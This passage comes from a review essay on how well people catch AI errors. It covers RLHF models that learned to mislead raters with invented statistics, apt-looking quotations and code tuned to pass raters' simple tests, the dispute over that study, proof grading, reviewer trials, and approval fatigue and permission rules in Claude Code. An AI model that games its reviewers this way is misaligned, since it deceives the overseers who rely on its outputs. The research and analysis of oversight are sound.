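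Then they compared how people judged each model's output before and after RLHF. For QuALITY they hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had 3 minutes per answer. For APPS they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. "Not sure" counted as a rejection.

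| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before | All judgements that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

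The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. They calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model's errors were not just errors on harder questions. Raters also didn't put in less effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY with both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people can't explain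 the result.

The raters' comments suggest how RLHF changed the model's output. Before RLHF, a wrong argument might defend one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, arguments stuck to one answer and backed it with invented statistics or with quotations that looked relevant. The programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear code made the error easy to find.

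The researchers also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than further training in general.

### The dispute over the missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but argue that much of the original paper's result came from serious bugs in the training code.

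They found that the QuALITY reward models never received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded right. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs but doesn't discuss what leaving out the story implies. The model being trained received only the opening of the story, usually about a tenth of it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare these shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 89% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore seldom had enough information to work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it anyway, so there was little for the model to learn except how to sound convincing.

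The critics then reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with Chatbot Arena preferences. With the original code, they reproduced the pattern in which the reward rose and accuracy slipped. Next they gave both models the whole story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts. They also had the newer model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, while the original model's had stayed near 50%.

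In a further run, the critics cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore explains the gain in accuracy, but either the newer model or the new instructions had removed the original decline. The critics didn't test those two changes separately, partly because they had limited computing power.

They also ran no human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the retrained model's remaining mistakes more convincing. A model can become more accurate and more misleading at once. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, the model would get 20 fewer wrong, but raters would still accept 21 wrong answers, compared with 23 before training.

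Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. A person with a few minutes can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates the supervision that real raters provide. They added that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

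The reply is partly reasonable about the reward model. A hurried rater also sees little of the source, but she can look up at least one quotation, while this reward model could look up nothing. The reply is less convincing about the model in training. Hiding most of the story from that model takes away its chance to be right, which a developer would normally try hard to avoid, and it doesn't imitate a hurried rater.

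The human results hold despite the criticism. Human raters who could read the passage accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after training. The model had learned to persuade a judge that couldn't see the passage, and the same persuasion worked on people who could. This fits Lang and colleagues' prediction about raters who see only part of what happened. The QuALITY experiment can't establish how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect is when the model and its judge can both see the evidence.

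The APPS result has held up better. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code. But they didn't rerun this experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The experiment's reward also imitated the raters fairly well. Its scores correlated with a rater's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters.

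Other research on training supports the same conclusion, but with weaker measures of what people believe. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. RLHF also made unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and misleading use of true statements more common. These results show that the language changed, but not that people accepted more falsehoods as a result.

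### Error verifiability

A justification is useful to a reviewer if it helps her accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it. A rater first judges an answer without any justification, and then the same rater or another one judges it with the justification. Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the verdict without the justification was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and let $c_j$ be the same for the verdict with the justification. The score is the average over the four possible combinations:

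$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{g=0}^{1} \sum_{b=0}^{1} P(c_j = 1 \mid G = g,\ c_0 = b).$$

Suppose that a rater who sees justifications catches 90% of the errors she would have caught without them, but only 30% of those she would have missed. She accepts 95% of the right answers she would have accepted without justifications and 80% of those she would have rejected. Her score is the average of the four rates, about 0.74. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time, because she judges every right answer correctly and every wrong answer incorrectly. The score weights the four groups equally, which makes it good for comparing justifications but less good for predicting results at work, where some of the groups may be very small.

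In one study, 19 undergraduates judged solutions to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is only four judgements, too few to show that the working did harm. The result does suggest that the working gave little help to students who could solve the problems themselves. AI raters that had to answer immediately, without reasoning, improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the working. A justification helps most when the judge can't do the task alone, but such a judge is also poorly equipped to notice when the justification is wrong.

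For the rest of the research, Zhu and colleagues relied on AI raters, whose agreement with the students was moderate. They followed two open models through the stages of their training. Accuracy rose, in one case by 56 points, while verifiability hardly changed. One stage, called direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Among one model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters would have accepted without an explanation, raters who saw the explanation caught 72% before this stage and 60% after it. This drop resembles the disputed finding about RLHF and comes from the normal training of a released model, with no missing stories, but it was measured with AI raters rather than people.

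More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability. This could be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where errors are harder to spot. Controlling for the verdict without a justification accounts for some of that difference in difficulty, but probably not all.

Rewriting the justifications with numbered steps, formal wording or simpler language didn't reliably help, and on school arithmetic every version made matters worse. Making the model sound uncertain when its own confidence was low didn't help much either. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. So even if confident wording is part of what makes models persuasive, toning it down won't help reviewers find the errors.

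Two methods that added new information did raise the verifiability score. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08, from starting scores of about 0.75, but didn't work consistently for factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim separately and marked the ones that looked false or that it couldn't verify, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The gains are modest, and the second method needs a checker with more knowledge than the model that answered. A developer with the most capable model available would have to get that knowledge elsewhere, such as from documents or human specialists.

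### Experts who grade proofs

The best evidence that people can recognize wrong arguments comes from mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs that six AI models had written for competition problems. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 57% of the proofs were wrong. Of more than 1,700 wrong solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and the rest were presented as finished proofs.

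Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. People sometimes quote this as the graders' accuracy, but it measures agreement. If each judge errs with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5% for each judge. On that assumption, the graders were right about 95% of the time.

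The assumption that the judges err independently is weak, because a really persuasive flaw would fool both. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proofs contained an error that no judge could find. Both judges would agree to accept those proofs, and the true error rate would be about 15% instead of 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. This confirms that experts miss errors, but disagreements can't reveal the errors that both judges missed.

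On problems with a numerical answer, OpenAI's o3 scored almost 30% lower when the judges required a valid proof as well as the correct answer. The judges had found faults in arguments whose conclusions were correct, and readers are especially likely to accept such arguments without careful checking.

The judges also had a lot of help. They had official solutions where these existed, written rules about which gaps were acceptable, and a coordinator who followed up on disagreements. They could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted. After the first few hundred proofs, they also received an AI-written list of possible problems with each one, which they said made them faster and more accurate. No one had trained the models to get past these judges.

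Grading is less consistent at the frontier of research. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently graded AI answers to 18 research-level questions. Their marks for progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90.4%, because four possible marks leave more room for disagreement than a choice between right and wrong. The experts agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty, which is what a reviewer needs to judge when nobody knows the right result yet.

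### Time, expertise and access to sources

| Task | Reviewers | Time for each item | What they could consult | How they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, after RLHF | 35 freelancers | 3 minutes | The whole passage | Accepted 65% to 70% of wrong answers |
| Programs, after RLHF | 10 students | 10 minutes | The program, which they could run | Accepted 48% of wrong programs |
| Quiz, with Claude arguing for the wrong answer | Members of an online panel | A live chat | Nothing outside the chat | Chose the wrong answer 45% of the time |
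| Reasoning puzzles, with an always-wrong adviser and no feedback | Undergraduates | Up to 5 minutes | Nothing outside the chat | Followed the adviser 48% of the time |
| Competition proofs | 13 former olympiad competitors and finalists | No fixed limit reported | Official solutions where available, and AI notes | Erred on about 5% of proofs, if errors were independent |

The proof graders did far better than anyone else in the table, but they also had more expertise, better sources and probably more time. None of the studies changed one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so comparing the studies can't show which condition mattered most. The tasks also differ, because a proof puts nearly everything a judge needs on the page, while an argument about a story depends on a text the judge may not have read.

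The QuALITY raters had the whole passage but only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at 250 words a minute. In practice they could search for a phrase or check one quotation, and the trained model was good at supplying quotations that appeared to fit. People with unlimited time can answer these questions, since that is how the makers of the test established the right answers. The raters' failure therefore shows that access to a source helps little without time to read it, and it may be weak evidence of what careful readers would accept.

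The programmers had more time and a better tool, since they could test a program by running it instead of relying on the author's explanation. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs, because the trained model's programs tended to pass the few simple tests that people write. An independent check helps less when training has, in effect, taught the model to pass it. Harder or less predictable tests would probably have caught more of the wrong programs, as the official tests did.

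Expertise lets a reviewer reach the answer without relying on the AI's argument. Quiz takers who knew the right answer could resist Claude and then trusted it less, while students who were guessing lacked this protection. A reference solution doesn't replace expertise, because it doesn't show where the error is in a proof that takes a different approach. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave official solutions to AI graders, the graders' accuracy barely changed. The human judges may have benefited more from the solutions, but nobody tested how well they would have done without them.

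## Trials of whether a human reviewer improves the finished work

A reviewer can catch many errors and still leave the finished work worse than she found it, because she also changes outputs that were right. Take a task with two possible answers, where refusing one means choosing the other. If a share $e$ of the AI's answers is wrong, and the reviewer has a detection rate $H$ and a false-rejection rate $F$, the share of final answers that are right is

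$$(1-e)(1-F) + eH.$$

This is better than accepting everything only if $H/F$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers lowers accuracy when only 5% of the AI's answers are wrong. If 30% are wrong, the same reviewer raises accuracy from 70% to 81%. Once the AI is right more than six times in seven, she lowers accuracy unless her own judgement improves too. False rejections do less damage if she redoes the rejected work instead of reversing the answer, because they may then only waste time.

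Most experiments with planted errors concentrate on the detection rate. Trials that score the finished work capture both effects at once.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most resembled human review.

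The researchers compared very different tasks using Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a normal curve, the average combination would do better than about 74% of unaided people. But combinations scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, which would put the average combination at about the 41st percentile of that baseline. Choosing the better of two measured scores after the fact makes the baseline slightly too hard to beat, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

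The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
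|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If people and the AI made independent errors, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. The participants came close to that limit on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews.

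Human-AI combinations did worse on decisions (−0.27) than on creative tasks such as writing (+0.19), although the gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no measurable difference.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the data. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

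Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone, perhaps only because they persuaded people to follow an AI that was better at the task. These comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models much less capable than current ones.

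### Better models, but no better work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how the finished work changes as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

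For the non-agentic tasks, which involved analysis and writing but no outside tools, Merali also collected 109 answers that 11 of the models produced on their own. Graders judged these answers by the same criteria.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6, with the best above 6 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | About 4.35 |

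When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The grades of people using the models did not rise. People using a weak model therefore produced better work than the model did alone, while people using a strong model produced worse work than it did alone. The benefit of better models seems to have been speed, since each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%.

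Merali concludes that participants improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse. The trial did not follow individual drafts, so this is an inference from group averages. Participants had a task and a chatbot rather than a finished draft to check. Some may never have seen the strong answer they supposedly spoiled, because they used the model for only part of the task or gave it poor instructions. The result is still surprising, because anyone with one of the best models could probably have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. Participants either never obtained that answer or did not recognise how good it was.

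The numbers are also less precise than they look in the table. The estimate is uncertain enough that people's grades could have risen by about a quarter of a point for each tenfold increase in compute, half as fast as the models' own grades. The AI-only results are based on about ten answers per model.

One management task was closer to review: participants had to correct a junior analyst's report on investing in Greece by checking it against two International Monetary Fund documents. The report contained wrong figures and had probably come from an AI. Merali classed this task as agentic, so it is not part of the comparison with AI working alone. None of the tasks resembled a multi-day project, and the models lacked most of the tools that current agents have.

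### Why people might check a better AI less

In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, participants who worked with an AI received a recommendation on every case, so their job was much closer to reviewing. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters worked either alone or with an AI whose approximate accuracy they knew. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main results cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

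| AI's recommendations | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. The weaker AI made people slower than they were without help, perhaps because they were weighing its advice against their own view, while the better one didn't make them much quicker. How often they clicked to see more of an application barely differed.

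Dell'Acqua explains the difference with a model of a recruiter who decides whether a case is worth checking. Let $p$ be the share of applicants who are qualified. The AI gives each applicant a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and a number $a$ describes how precise the AI is. At $a = 1$ the scores are useless, and as $a$ grows they approach certainty. After seeing a score, the recruiter puts the chance that the applicant is qualified at

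$$P = \frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1} + (1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}.$$

Checking costs her effort worth $C$, measured against a value of 1 for a correct decision, and always reveals the truth. She therefore checks only when $P$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise AI pushes $P$ towards 0 or 1, so she checks fewer cases. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified and $C$ is 0.1:

| AI's accuracy alone | Cases she checks | Accuracy of her decisions |
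|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 97% | 10% | 99.3% |

Improving the AI from 75% to 85% makes the reviewer's decisions slightly worse, because she checks less and the better advice doesn't fully make up for it. If the AI improves further, her decisions get better. She is behaving sensibly in every case, since the checks she skips would take more effort than they are worth to her. An employer who loses more from a mistake than she does would want her to check more.

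The experiment supports the prediction about effort better than the one about accuracy. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also points out that, besides giving different figures for the two systems, the instructions said one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect.

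Collins makes the more basic objection that the model cannot produce the recruiters' results. The AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. This cannot happen in the model, which assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so more attention would not necessarily have helped.

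### Right answers that reviewers reject

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, so they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, even if they caught none of its errors. If they caught a third of its errors, they must have overturned about 18% of the correct ones.

In the group whose AI was always right, every departure from its advice was a false rejection. Recruiters rejected about 15% of its recommendations, even though their instructions put its accuracy above 99% and they had tested it on eight applications with feedback. Experience made this worse, as the AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 points but that of more experienced ones by only 11. With the 75%-accurate AI, the experienced recruiters gained about 3 points and the others almost nothing. Experts' independence therefore helps them correct a mediocre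 system but can limit how much they gain from a very good one.

Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own views, although two readings of the same scan share much of their evidence. This finding can be consistent with the mammogram experiment in which radiologists followed planted wrong suggestions, because a reader can ignore good advice on some cases and accept bad advice on others, especially if she cannot tell good advice from bad.

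A reviewer can reject correct work even with a reference answer to check against. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics with their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Without hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right. The graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found. Two other problems had left a convention unspecified, so the researchers widened the marking key to accept the agents' choices.

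A reference answer can also be wrong. Suppose a model is right on 98% of such problems, the experts' solutions are right on 95%, and the errors are independent. The two will disagree on about 7 problems in 100, and the model will be right on roughly 5 of those. A reviewer who treats every mismatch as the model's error would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Physicists can settle such disputes by redoing the calculation. In fields without a comparable test, people may never notice a false rejection, since they have less reason to investigate an answer they discarded than one that failed after they relied on it.

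### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Critics of the trial that gave doctors faulty ChatGPT advice objected that wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the kind of comparison needed to test this objection.

Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI. In one version the grade was too harsh, because four of the student's five answers were right and the work deserved 8. In the other it was too lenient, because only one answer was right and the work deserved 2. The teachers received a list showing which answers were right, then gave their own grade. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the one the work deserved.

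| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In the harsh version, the AI label increased the distance by 0.2 points (about 14%), or by 0.3 points (22%) after adjustment for differences between teachers. The label made no measurable difference in the lenient version.

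The AI label therefore had an effect of its own, but it was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh grade, and had the marked answers in front of them, their grades were off by 1.4 points on average. The trial had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it cannot show how much of that error came from the suggested grade. Every suggestion was wrong, so the trial also did not measure how often teachers reject correct grades.

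Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability. But they asked about those views only after the teachers had graded, and teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, which makes simple admiration for the AI an unlikely explanation. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. At most, these differences are a reason not to assume that people comfortable with AI will oversee it better.

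### Weaker, equal and better models

A reviewer has most to offer when she knows the subject better than the model does, but a weak model can also make her work worse. The management scholar Ethan Mollick describes a consulting task that researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong. Consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI but only 60% to 70% of the time with it. Knowing that the model is weak helps. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), people who relied on a poor AI adviser to detect lies did worse than they would have done alone, but their accuracy recovered once the researchers revealed how poor the adviser was.

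If a reviewer and a model are equally accurate, the benefit of combining them depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 75% of the time on two-option questions and their errors are independent. They disagree on 37.5% of questions, and each is right in half of those cases. Always siding with the same one gives 75% accuracy, while someone who could always tell which was right would reach 94%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed systematically. Pooling several opinions in this way differs from asking one person to approve a machine's answer.

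Keeping people in charge of AI does not guarantee better work than people produce without it. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of team on assessing whether social science research could be reproduced, which is itself a form of review. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but no better than the teams without AI.

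When the model is clearly better than the reviewer, as participants in the heart-sounds trial believed theirs to be, her disagreement is weak evidence that the model is wrong. She improves the result only if she can identify the model's mistakes, for instance because she has information about the patient that the model lacks, or can test the answer another way. Otherwise she should leave the answer alone, and her time would be better spent on a part of the work that she does well.

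These trials do not settle whether a person should be responsible for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and then the useful comparison is with people working alone. Accuracy scores do not measure whether someone can explain a decision, hear an appeal or answer for the harm it causes. A legitimate judgement can also be scored as an error. Some of the Greek teachers said they consider a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading, none of which appears in a list of right and wrong answers. If a reviewer made many drafts slightly worse but stopped one disastrous decision, the average grade would barely reflect the benefit.

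## Records and case reports from software, courts and science

Records from ordinary work show what reviewers approved, refused, discussed and later repaired, but not the errors that everyone missed.

### Approving an agent's actions

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The rate may have risen because users became less careful or because the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

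The approval rate can't show whether users catch dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, catching all of them instead of none lowers a user's approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Users reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure vigilance either. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command.

Many commands run without a person reviewing them first. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. About 62% of users had turned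 prompts off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

These settings are better evidence of approval fatigue than the approval rate, because people have to change them deliberately. Some of the rules are probably sensible, such as letting the agent run a project's tests. But the rules mean that coverage is well below 100% even in a product built around manual approval, and that the 97% applies only to commands that still produce a prompt.

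Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, rating harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Actions rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

Users chose their own mode, and those who let the automated check decide might have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make the check look worse than it is. They might also have worked mostly on test systems where little can go wrong, which would make it look better than it is. Some people in the manual group probably had standing rules, so a harmful command may have run without anyone seeing it.

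The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose that 63 sessions in each group contained serious unintended harm and that Anthropic's safety system flagged all of them. If it also flagged 937 harmless sessions under manual approval and 2,562 under the automated check, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both groups had the same number of harmful sessions. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out. A study could rule it out by assigning sessions to the two modes at random and grading a sample of all sessions, whether or not they were flagged.

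The result agrees with Anthropic's tester study, in which people missed most dangerous commands. Neither shows whether a careful person would do better than the automated check. In an earlier internal test, the check let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### One company's code reviews

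Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before merging it into the shared code. *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset, contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 code repositories. The true number is higher because, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset misses AI-written code that people submit under their own names with no label or other trace of the agent.

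The most detailed record of how this volume affects reviewers comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of new pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

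| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People did more review work, even though the percentage of pull requests with a human comment fell. If the two sets of figures share a baseline, there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

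The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what the capacity formula predicts for reviewers who are already fully occupied. However, reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, and the records don't show how long they spent on it.

After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay doesn't seem to come from authors redoing bad work. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewing time.

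Less human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. However, developers' bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, while their pull requests overall grew to 1.8 times. The extra fixes may have repaired new AI-written faults, or old ones that nobody had had time to fix. The company's data can't be used to distinguish the two, and they don't cover service failures or undiscovered faults.

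The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new repositories, so its output probably grew more than most firms could expect, and its reviewers may also have been under more strain. Another firm could limit the strain on reviewers by setting a target for review alongside the one for output, as the researchers recommend.

### Whether reviewers become less critical

The company study couldn't show whether individual reviewers lowered their standards. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in public projects, using data from about seven months of 2025. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

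Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. While 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving.

Several checks suggest that the pattern is specific to agents' code. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Yu and colleagues conclude that the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes inspect the next one less closely.

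Reviewers may have commented less because they had learned to trust better code. The researchers' main argument against this explanation is that trust alone wouldn't make people comment less. That argument is weak because reviewers comment mostly when they find something to object to, so better code would draw fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code they saw as they gained experience. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and without one, nobody can tell justified approval from carelessness.

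*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in its sample of public projects had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests.

Both findings could be true, because one concerns whether anybody reviewed a change and the other concerns what experienced reviewers did when they reviewed one. Projects might have begun to require a review of every change made by an agent while reviewers became quicker to approve.

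Counting reviews also requires deciding who is independent. In the second study, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. The corresponding share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as an author checking her own work. She didn't write the code, so she may notice problems an author would miss, but she asked for it and has a reason to want it finished.

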